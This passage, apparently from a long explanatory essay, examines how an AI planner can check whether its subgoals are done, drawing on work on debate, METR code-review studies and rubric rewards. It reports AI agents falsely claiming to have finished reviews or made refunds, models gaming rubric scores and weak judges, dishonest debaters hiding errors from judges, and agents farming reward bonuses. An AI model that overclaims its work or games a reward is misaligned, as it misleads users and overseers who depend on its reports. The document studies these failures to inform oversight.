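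One reply was that sending work back helps less against an adversary, who will look for flawed work that the checker will accept. The checker then has to be right about every possible input, including inputs designed to fool it. By this argument, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because a reviewer is allowed to miss some of the errors.

A commenter defended checking, arguing that people can delegate work if they have a meaningful chance of catching fraud. A second agent can help by pointing out flaws. A security hole in a program may be very hard to find, but anyone who finds one can prove it by attacking the program. The commenter had looked at entries from a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Someone else objected that finding and fixing flaws one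 at a time never shows that none remain.

A more technical objection on the Alignment Forum copy of the post is that Wentworth compares writing one program with judging all programs, which are different problems. For a fixed yes-or-no question, checking can't be harder than solving if the checker may use any valid method, because it can ignore the submitted proof and solve the problem itself. This doesn't work for a step with many acceptable results, such as translating a module, because the checker's own correct translation may differ from a correct one submitted to it.

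How hard a result is to check can also depend on what its maker supplies with it. One commenter gave the example of multiplying two large primes, which is easy to do. Someone who sees only the result would have a hard time confirming that it is the product of exactly two primes, but the check is easy if the maker also supplies the primes.

### Subgoals a planner chooses for itself

The replies to Wentworth apply best to a planner that chooses its own steps. It can favour steps that leave evidence behind and drop steps it cannot check. For example, an agent that translates a program can record which new function replaces which old one, just as someone who multiplies two primes can keep a record of them. The halting problem does not obstruct such a planner, because it never has to judge arbitrary programs.

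However, a planner that rejects every doubtful step will discard some good ones, and if every route to the goal contains a step it can't check, it will find no plan. This policy also doesn't help when the checker mistakenly marks a step as verified, because the checker won't send that step back.

Wentworth's argument is stronger when another agent supplies the step, or when the criterion covers a huge number of cases. One image can confirm that "the cup is in the rack", but "the new function always gives the same result as the old one" covers every possible input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years, while translating the function may take a minute. A mathematical proof could cover every input at once, and the agent can make a proof easier to find by writing the function simply.

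As the knapsack problem showed, a process verifier can be much harder to build than a completion check for the same step. Most examples in the dispute are about whether finished work has some property, so even the most optimistic replies don't show that a planner can easily tell whether a step was worth taking.

In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suggested that he and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagree largely because Christiano thinks verification is generally easy. If it were, Wentworth wrote, delegation would be viable in some deep and general sense. But Christiano had also helped identify a kind of argument that is very hard to check, even with a second agent looking for the flaw.

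### Obfuscated arguments

AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is a method for judging answers that are too complex for a person to check directly. One AI defends an answer by splitting it into simpler claims. A second AI picks a claim to challenge, the first splits that claim further, and so on until the disagreement is small enough for a person to judge. The judge has to examine only one branch of the argument, so the method catches a mistake only if the second AI picks a branch that contains one.

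In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges, using physics questions among others. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. These obfuscated arguments hide a few false steps among many true ones. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

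Barnes and Christiano also described how to construct an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer, then repeats the process many times. The debater doesn't need to know where the error is, so the opponent can't find it by questioning the debater.

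A judge can't reject all long arguments with many uncertain steps, because correct arguments can look the same. One honest argument that Barnes and Christiano use as an example already had about 30 claims when the debaters had written out less than half of it. On the claims they had broken down furthest, the largest disagreement was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. Small differences like this matter in a long argument. If 30 independent claims are each 99% likely to be true, there is a 74% chance that all of them are. At 96% each, the chance is only 29%. A judge would have to tell 99% from 96% to know whether to believe the conclusion, and few people can judge probabilities that precisely.

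### Hiding a factor

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about whether a very large number is prime. The number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can establish that it isn't prime with the Miller-Rabin test, which is fast but doesn't reveal the factors. A simpler test shows how this is possible. If 15 were prime, dividing 2^14 by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 4, so 15 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5.

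Alice dishonestly claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. For the much smaller number 10,403, she would only have to cover the numbers from 2 to 101, because a number that isn't prime always has a factor no larger than its square root. If she uses ten intervals of ten numbers each, nine of her ten claims are true, and only the claim about 92 to 101 is false, since 10,403 = 101 × 103.

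Bob can find this factor with at most 100 divisions. But if the number has 617 digits, there are about 10^308 possible factors. Bob knows that at least one of Alice's claims is false, though no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer quickly find out which. He could pick an interval at random, have Alice divide it into ten smaller ones, and repeat this until a single number is left, after about 308 rounds. One division would then show whether that number is a factor, but the chance that it is would be only about 1 in 10^308.

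Alice's split is logically sound. If all her claims were true, the number would be prime. The claims at the end are easy to check, but the debaters have no quick way to check the ones in between. The earlier search for a fault among 1,024 program changes was quick because each test showed which half contained the fault. If the debaters had a similar test for whether an interval contains a factor, Bob could find a factor in about 1,024 tests.

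Barnes and Christiano had used a similar example, but they didn't expect it to cause trouble in practice. The honest and dishonest arguments look so different that a judge could learn to distrust the dishonest ones. They were more worried about their physics arguments, where they saw no obvious difference between the two.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by giving Bob an easier task. In their version of debate, he estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She gains points in proportion to his error if she is right, and loses points if she is wrong. The debate continues on the claim she picked, and a human judgement settles the last round.

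In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks one at random and says 90% is too low. If the truth came out immediately, she would gain 0.1 points nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 points the other time, for an average of zero. She can do better only if she has some idea where the factor is.

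The rules also reward Alice for spotting inconsistencies between Bob's estimates in successive rounds. If he treated the ten claims as independent, his estimates would imply a 35% chance that all of them were true and the number was prime, which would contradict his earlier certainty that it was not prime. Bob avoids the contradiction by estimating the claims' probabilities jointly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward without using much more computation than she does. But the computation he needs grows in proportion to q · 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts Alice splits each claim into. This factor is 128 for two parts and about ten billion for ten, so she must split each claim into only a few parts. The proof's procedure for constructing Bob's strategy requires the correct answers, so developers would have to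 rely on training to find a good strategy, and whether training would succeed is an open question.

The method also assumes that an honest Alice can correctly answer every part of her own argument, and that the final human judgements are right. Irving added another condition in the comments on a summary of the work, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025): Alice and Bob need similar abilities and knowledge. If Alice were a much stronger model, she might be able to locate the flaw when Bob can't.

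### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

The most restrictive assumption is that an honest Alice can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on any small set of claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each claim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρ · ε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. (The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.)

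*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) compares two arguments that both rest on a majority of published papers. Suppose there are 99 relevant papers and Alice says that 66 support her conclusion. If the conclusion is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking ten of them at random would reveal an error about 96% of the time. If she says that only 50 support it, a single error is enough to overturn the majority, and checking ten would find that error only 20% of the time. The value of ρ is about 4 for the first argument and 50 for the second.

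In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, he picks a claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so he doesn't need to know which claims are false. If Alice's answer is wrong and the debate has d rounds, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With three rounds and a ρ of 4, that is at least 1/64, whereas splitting every claim into 99 parts three times would produce 970,299 claims to check. This guarantee holds for each question, while the one from Brown-Cohen and colleagues holds only on average over many questions.

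Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking questions. Redesigning the debate therefore can't make it work for arguments that are too sensitive, unless the new design uses another source of information.

This is a problem for plans, because a plan usually works only if every step does. An argument that needs all of its n claims to be true has a ρ of n, the highest value possible. This hardly matters for a 20-step household plan, since a robot can check every step with a camera. It matters more when there are many parts and each takes a long time to check. Suppose an agent has translated a program with 500 modules. Every module passes its tests, but users report that a total is occasionally wrong, so the agent knows that some module is faulty. If the error is too rare to reproduce and a close inspection takes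 a day per module, finding one faulty module will take about 250 days on average, even if no one is dishonest.

More evidence can make an argument stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that if each basic claim has enough independent evidence, Alice can combine it by majority vote so that a few errors don't change the conclusion. As with the voting in MAKER, the system that solved the million-step puzzle, this works poorly if errors tend to occur together. Brown-Cohen and Irving also question whether a human judge could tell if the evidence is independent.

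Beth Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it solved her original examples. In her comments on the summary, she pointed out that the stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She also noted that a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring arguments that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part is accepting the honest ones that look similar. Like sending back every doubtful program, the protocol rejects some correct work along with the incorrect.

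The question about the large number also has an honest argument whose parts are much easier to check. In Barnes and Christiano's version, the first part is that a certain mathematical lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma makes the primality test reliable. If one of these were false, someone who understood the mathematics could probably tell which. Both arguments split the question into simpler claims, but only this one uses claims that the debaters know how to judge. A planner therefore has to do more than divide a goal into smaller steps. It has to choose steps for which someone can tell success from failure.

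## What goes wrong when no one can say objectively whether a step is done?

If an agent can't check whether a step is done, it can't determine when to stop, what to repeat after a failure, or which plan to prefer next time. How serious this is depends on why the check is missing. People call a result "not observable" in four situations, and restoring trust between two teams involves all of them.

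### Four reasons why a check may be missing

**The fact exists but is hidden.** Suppose one team secretly keeps a copy of a shared customer list because it expects the other team to make mistakes. Whether it still uses the copy is a fact that computer records would settle. Until the agent sees those records, its belief state includes both possibilities, as it would for a cup behind a closed dishwasher door.

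**The outcome hasn't happened yet.** The company wants to know whether the teams will help each other in the next emergency. If that emergency is eight months away, no one can observe the outcome today. The agent can look for early signs, but it needs past cases to know how well those signs predict the outcome.

**Competent judges disagree.** Two experienced managers read the same messages and attend the same meetings. One concludes that the teams trust each other again because they deliver work to each other on time. The other disagrees because the teams insist on having every promise in writing. More evidence wouldn't settle this, because the managers agree on the facts and differ over what trust requires.

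**The criterion changes.** The company first asks the agent to stop its teams from arguing. After a dozen private talks, the agent learns that the teams stopped arguing because they stopped speaking. The company then decides it would rather have them argue openly and settle their disagreements. The step "two weeks without an argument" had passed its completion check, but it now seems to be part of the problem.

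| Reason | Would a better sensor help? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact | Yes, unless looking changes what people do | Access to records |
| Future fact | Not before the event | Time, or early signs with a known record |
| Disagreement | Only if the judges disagree about the facts | An agreed standard, or someone with authority to decide |
| Changing criterion | No; it may even bring the change forward | A decision about which version counts |

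A step can have several of these problems at once. For the step "both teams accept one account of the quarrel", the members' private opinions are hidden, and managers may disagree about whether grudging agreement counts as acceptance.

### Wicked problems

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, gave the best-known account of such tasks in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called problems such as where to build a motorway or how to reduce street crime "wicked", and contrasted them with "tame" ones such as solving an equation. Of their ten properties of wicked problems, five bear directly on checking:

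- There is no definitive statement of the problem, because how people understand it depends on the solutions they have in mind.
- There is no stopping rule. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.
- Solutions are better or worse, not true or false, and people with different interests judge them differently.
- There is no immediate or final test of a solution. Its consequences continue for years, and later harm may outweigh early benefits.
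- Every attempt counts. A city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then remove it without lasting effects.

The first property resembles the changing criterion, the third resembles the disagreement between judges, and the fourth resembles the fact that lies in the future. A hidden fact alone doesn't make a problem wicked in this sense. For example, a bomb disposal expert may not know which wire is live, but everyone agrees on what would count as success.

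Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, gave a more hopeful account the same year. He doesn't mention Rittel and Webber, but his argument works as a reply to them. He lists six characteristics of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing a solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The others require, roughly, that the solver can represent all the relevant states, moves and knowledge, predict the effects of its actions exactly, and do all this with a practical amount of computation.

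Few real problems meet this standard. According to Simon, even chess doesn't. A best move exists in principle, but a program can't compute it, so it chooses the move with the highest estimated score, which may lose the game. Simon concluded that there is no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that people make problems well structured by preparing them for a solver.

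Simon's main example is an architect designing a house, a problem he calls "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large". At the start, there is no definite test of a good design and no complete list of possible designs. The architect divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, then divides the structure into supports, roofing, outer covering and utilities. On reaching the heating, the architect recalls the requirements or finds them in a handbook, such as keeping the rooms at 70 °F when it is −5 °F outside. This subproblem has a clear test, although the architect didn't have it in mind at the start.

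Organisations work in a similar way. Simon quotes a description of how the British navy designed battleships in the 1920s. The naval chiefs set the speed, range, guns and armour in general terms, and about 14 departments then worked on their own parts. Late in the process, the departments usually found that their requirements conflicted, and they met to agree on compromises.

Simon's account shows that an agent can make progress without a test of the whole, but not that the result will be good. He notes that the solver may neglect connections between subproblems, or may undo an earlier solution after forgetting the reasons for it. The finished house can then pass every test the architect thinks of at the end and still violate a requirement that it met earlier, and the architect may never think of other requirements.

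This makes the two accounts compatible. Rittel and Webber are mainly concerned with judging the outcome, and Simon with how people get the work done. An agent in the trust task can turn "hold a joint meeting" into a well-structured problem with a date, a room and a list of people. Even if it solves 20 such problems, the company still has to judge whether the teams trust each other.

### How the planning loop breaks down

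If an agent can't tell whether a step is complete, it needs some other rule for ending the step. For example, it might end a step meant to settle a quarrel after exactly three joint meetings. Three meetings may be too few to settle the quarrel, or the third may restart a quarrel that was already settled.

Agents without clear feedback can repeat failed actions or stop too early. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, examined failed runs in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). More than a third of GPT-4's 31 failures came from repeating actions that had already failed. Only two of the 32 failures by o1, a later model, had this cause, but half came from abandoning the task too early, which included submitting work without checking it. Both models are now old, and o1's failures may have come from harder tasks.

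Telling an agent to recheck its work doesn't replace an objective check. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that models can replace correct answers with wrong ones when asked to reconsider. It also warns against experiments that use the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, since an agent in real use doesn't have them. By the earlier retry formula, retrying gains nothing if the agent rejects good and bad results at the same rate.

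When the whole plan fails, the agent also has to find which step caused the failure. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of long tasks, observe that a single final result becomes less informative as tasks grow longer. If the trust plan had ten steps and the teams are still hostile, any of 1,023 combinations of steps could have gone wrong, even before counting outside causes such as a budget cut. The software agent in an earlier example needed only ten tests to find one fault among 1,024 changes because it could run any earlier version of the program, but no one can rerun the quarrel without the apology to see whether the apology made a difference.

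Rittel and Webber also saw that people can explain a failure in several ways, and that the explanation they choose determines what they do next. If the agent blames the joint meeting, it will plan a better one. If it blames one of the managers, it may recommend replacing that manager. The evidence may fit both explanations equally well.

Without a reliable test, planners also struggle to learn which way of dividing a task works best. Suppose one plan for restoring trust between two teams starts with private talks and succeeds half the time, and another starts with a joint project and succeeds 65% of the time. Even with a perfect test of trust, a company would need to try each plan on about 170 pairs of teams to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the test is right only 80% of the time, the apparent difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to nine, and the company needs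 about 480 pairs for each plan. Few companies have that many pairs of teams in conflict.

Finally, the meaning of the goal can drift. "Restore trust" becomes "get both teams to accept one account", then "get both teams to sign a statement", then "collect the signatures by Friday". Each version is a reasonable way to make the previous one more definite, but the last can be met even if the people who sign still resent the other team. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler case, in which an agent researches a topic on the web and forgets an early formatting requirement before it edits the document.

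Their system therefore keeps the original request and compares the finished product with it. On 104 everyday tasks, such as preparing reports and slides, adding this check and a repair stage raised the average score from 77.1 to 80.4 out of 100. The comparison works well for a forgotten formatting rule because the request states the rule. It helps less with a word such as "trust", whose meaning the request leaves open. It also can't distinguish drift from a justified change of criterion that the company knowingly accepted, such as allowing open arguments, because both make the final product depart from the original request.

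### From passing tests to passing review

In software, researchers can measure what happens when human judgement replaces a test by grading the same code both ways. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this with 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests written by the projects' developers in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found none that a project could accept without further work.

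Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or typing errors. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original developers had taken for a whole issue. Four solutions are too few to estimate precisely how much test-passing code projects could accept as it stood. Even if the share were 60%, a sample of four would contain no acceptable solution about one time in 40.

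A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues.

METR also had the maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to correct for strict or inconsistent reviewing, so a model whose patches passed review 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this correction, roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests were still not good enough to accept. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under review than on the tests, or 35 points lower without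 the correction.

The 68% is useful evidence about disagreement between competent judges, since someone with authority had once accepted every one of those patches. Part of the disagreement may come from changed standards, or from reviewers being unable to run the projects' usual automatic checks. The reviewers also rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

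Small disagreements still matter in a long plan. If a plan needs 20 approvals and each good step has an independent 68% chance of getting one, all 20 steps will pass at the first review only about once in 2,200 attempts.

Changing the judge can also change scores, and therefore rankings, when the judge is an AI. Zheng and colleagues used a benchmark in which an AI model grades each product against a list of requirements, 767 in all. When two versions of Google's Gemini graded the same results, one gave an average score 3.12 points lower than the other. That difference is larger than the 2.2-point lead their best system had over its closest rival, and different judges graded the two systems. Zheng and colleagues used the stricter version for their own system, so its true lead may be larger.

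### Longer, less practised or graded more strictly?

A lower score under human review doesn't prove that the lack of an objective test caused the failure. In both of METR's code studies, the two grades apply to the same work, so stricter grading can explain the gap between them but longer tasks can't. The reviewers in 2025 looked for documentation, good formatting and new tests, none of which the original tests measured. Some of these requirements are as objective as the tests, since a program can detect a formatting error.

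In the 2026 study, the maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the original issue. The last two are mostly matters of fact that better tests could reveal. Only the judgements about quality come close to being cases where competent people disagree about the standard. The subjective part of the problem is therefore smaller than the size of the gap suggests.

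METR's main analysis also counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected by the maintainers, so before the correction, the score under maintainer review could not exceed the test score. Counting them this way probably made little difference. When maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, they found acceptable ones for only one.

Another possible explanation is that models have had more practice at passing tests than at satisfying a maintainer, because AI developers train them extensively on tasks that a program can score. The agents also had only one attempt at each issue, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and suggests that better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year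 old.

People can struggle with unwritten standards too. In its 2025 work on long tasks, METR gave outside contractors some issues from one of its own software projects. One contractor spent 113 minutes on an issue that a maintainer had solved in 20. The project's maintainers scored the contractor's work at 0.25 out of 1, meaning it needed changes before they could accept it. An agent may fail in the same way because it doesn't know the project, even if the standard is clear to the maintainers.

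Length and practice matter more in METR's analysis of "messy" tasks, because it compares different tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR rated its tasks on 16 properties that make real work harder than benchmarks, including mistakes the agent can't reverse, uncertainty about whether its own actions caused an event, and success that is hard to measure. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but newer models improved at about the same rate on messy tasks as on tidy ones.

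Messier tasks also tended to take longer, and METR chose the properties partly because it expected them to affect agents' performance, so the comparison can't show how much any one property hurts performance. A more basic limit is that every task in the analysis had an automatic score. In two of the tasks that were hardest for their length, the agent had to guess a hidden mathematical function and could not gather information about it freely. The agent lacked feedback, but the researchers knew the answer. The analysis therefore provides some evidence about what happens when facts are hidden from the agent, but very little about what happens when the criteria are disputed or change.

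### False claims of completion

When there is no test, the easiest substitute is asking the agent whether it has finished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how closely such reports match what agents did. They asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review collections of files, such as mathematical proofs or a payments service's code. They then compared each final report with a record of the files the agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single distinctive line from it.

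The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent misled the user in its report, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the unopened files. Claude Opus 5 misled users least often, in 59% of its incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6-luna most often, in 96%. More capable models within a family were not clearly more honest about incomplete work.

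The false reports also hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, such as security problems. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed more, 77%, but their users knew that defects might remain.

Delegating parts of the work didn't solve the problem. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use other agents as helpers, the models more often opened every file. But when a review still had gaps, the models failed to disclose them in 83% to 100% of reports, depending on the model.

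These five review tasks were deliberately demanding, so the rates may not apply to ordinary work. In all five, anyone with the agent's record could check which files it had opened, so the experiment also doesn't compare tasks with and without an objective test. Still, if an agent misreports something that its own record would settle, its word is weak evidence that a step with no objective test is done, such as getting two teams to trust each other again.

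*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) offers some evidence that an independent check on an agent's work makes a difference. Advani studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, using a database to check whether each agent had done what the customer needed. In 45% of failed airline cases and 47% of failed retail cases, the agent claimed success, for example by announcing a refund it had never made.

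In telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the state of the device, the agent claimed success in only 3% of failed cases and admitted failure or handed the customer to someone else in 79%. This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when the other party can check them. But the three kinds of service differ in other ways, and Advani notes that establishing the cause would take more settings like telephone support.

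An observer who could read only the conversation was much less useful. Advani had five AI models judge whether the agents had succeeded, using several sets of instructions. At best, a judge rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A full description of what the agent should have done didn't raise that figure. The judges tended to believe agents that ended with confident phrases such as "successfully updated". Newer judges might do better, but judging a trust plan would be harder, because no database records whether the teams trust each other.

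## Can a goal with no objective test be given checkable steps?

People can attach checkable steps to almost any goal, but the checks cover only what someone thought to write down or knew how to measure. If developers reward an agent for passing the checks, it may learn to pass them without getting closer to the goal. Several methods limit this problem, and each would help somewhat with a goal such as restoring trust between two teams.

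### Writing the test before the work

The simplest method is to decide what will count as success before the agent starts. A developer translating a program can first write tests for the old version, which fits Wei's remark that preparation can make work easier to check. For a judgement such as "this is good medical advice", the usual equivalent is a rubric, a list of smaller criteria that a judge can check one by one.

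Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give those that earn a high reward. For each medical or scientific question, a stronger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each by its importance. A judge model then scored the answers. One way to compute the score is to add up weights:

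score = total weight of the criteria the answer meets / total weight of all the criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Another version, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating, worked better overall.

The table compares models trained with different kinds of rating. They were tested on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors.

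| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

The rubric added about eight points when no reference answer was available and about four when one was. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question. HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, which may favour models trained on them. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the best rubric method improved on direct ratings by a relative 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

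In the trust task, writing a rubric would force the two managers to discover, before the agent starts, that they disagree about what trust requires. Suppose they settle on ten criteria. Two are essential: both teams have kept their promises for a month, and members ask each other for help without going through a manager. Four others are important, and four are optional, such as holding a joint meeting. The weights add up to 6, and the essential criteria account for 2 of that. An agent that meets only the two essential criteria therefore scores 33%, while one that meets only the other eight scores 67%.

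### When easy criteria make up for hard ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that models can learn to exploit a score that adds up criteria. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on such a score raised its rubric score on medical questions from 26.6 to 32.1. But on the same questions, its score on doctors' criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long as before. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text. Two judge models, given no rubric, preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons. Both preferred the trained model for creative writing and general dialogue, so the damage depends on the subject.

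Shortening the answers by 42% didn't help. Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met all of its criteria, recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version also listed conditions that would void a group, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8 and the rubric score to 35.0. The untrained model still scored far higher on the doctors' criteria, at 54.1, although its answers left out much of what the rubrics asked for.

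The managers could use the same method by giving no credit for the joint meeting unless the teams also keep the promises they make there. But they would still have to think of every important criterion.

A rubric can fail because the judge applies it badly or because it leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two causes. They had three stronger judges check criteria that a model had newly satisfied according to the judge used in training. With a weak training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a strong training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the rejected cases, the criterion had two requirements and the training judge gave credit when only one was met, which is a reason to check each requirement separately before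 combining the results.

Training with the strong judge didn't fix the gaps in the rubrics. Judges that used the rubric still preferred the trained model to the original, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Another method is to use a proxy. For trust, this might be how often members of one team ask the other for help. The difficulty is Goodhart's law: when people or programs try hard to improve a measure, it tends to stop tracking what it stood for. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, discuss several forms of this, and three of them could affect the trust task:

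- **Causal.** Acting on the proxy can break its link with the goal. Teams that trust each other may have lunch together, but ordering them to have lunch together may not create trust.
- **Extremal.** Very high scores often come from unusual cases. Fewer arguments are usually a good sign, but none at all may mean silence, as in the earlier example.
- **Adversarial.** Someone may respond to the choice of proxy. If members learn that the agent will leave them alone once they rate their trust at four out of five, they may all answer "four".

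Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers by selecting shots, putting them in order, cutting them and adding sound. One version received a reward only for the finished trailer. For two others, an AI judge also scored every turn, for example on whether the model had used its tools well.

When the weight on these step scores stayed constant, the scores kept rising late in training while the results got worse. The model inspected more footage and reasoned longer, but often used up its budget before delivering anything. The table gives averages for 81 tasks from films not used in training, with four attempts at each task.

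| Reward during training | Overall score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Final result only | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Final result and step scores, constant weight | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Final result and step scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

A change in the judge's preferences can't explain the decline, because a program graded two of the four kinds of task by comparing the answer with the real trailer. On selecting shots, training with constant step scores lowered the model's score from 0.657 to 0.482, while rewarding only the final result raised it to 0.821.

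Step scores still helped with the longest type of task, adding sound and transitions, which took more than 60 turns on average. Rewarding only the final result gave a score of 0.201. Adding constant step scores raised it to 0.239, and fading them out between updates 20 and 30 of 50 raised it to 0.293. Step scores may have helped because long attempts mix good and bad turns, and a single final reward credits them all equally. A proxy can therefore help guide early training even if it would be harmful to keep optimizing for it permanently.

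One safeguard is to keep a second measure that the training doesn't use. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If only the training judge's scores keep rising, the model is probably exploiting that judge. The company could similarly give its agent a target for requests for help, while someone else tracks how often members insist on having promises in writing. This works only while neither the agent nor the teams try to improve the second measure.

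### Bonuses that an agent can farm

A bonus for reaching a milestone can make an agent learn faster, but it can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. Klassen (2016) gives an example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides. A cyclist moves left or right along a row of positions, losing one point per move and gaining 100 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end. To encourage progress, the designer adds three points for each move to the right. Each of those moves now gains two points, while a move to the left still loses one, so going right and then back left gains one point. The cyclist can therefore always score more by repeating this once more before heading for the goal.

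In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

Language models that are rewarded for individual steps can raise that reward by changing how they divide up their work. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that models wrote solutions with more and more steps when the average step score made up 40% of the reward. Under a different scoring rule, the solutions shrank to a single step. An agent that writes its own plan could do the same with subgoals if it earned a reward for each one it completed.

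### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add bonuses without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how quickly future rewards lose value. If γ is 1, they keep their full value and the bonus is simply the change in potential. Over a run that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the bonuses add up to

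[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

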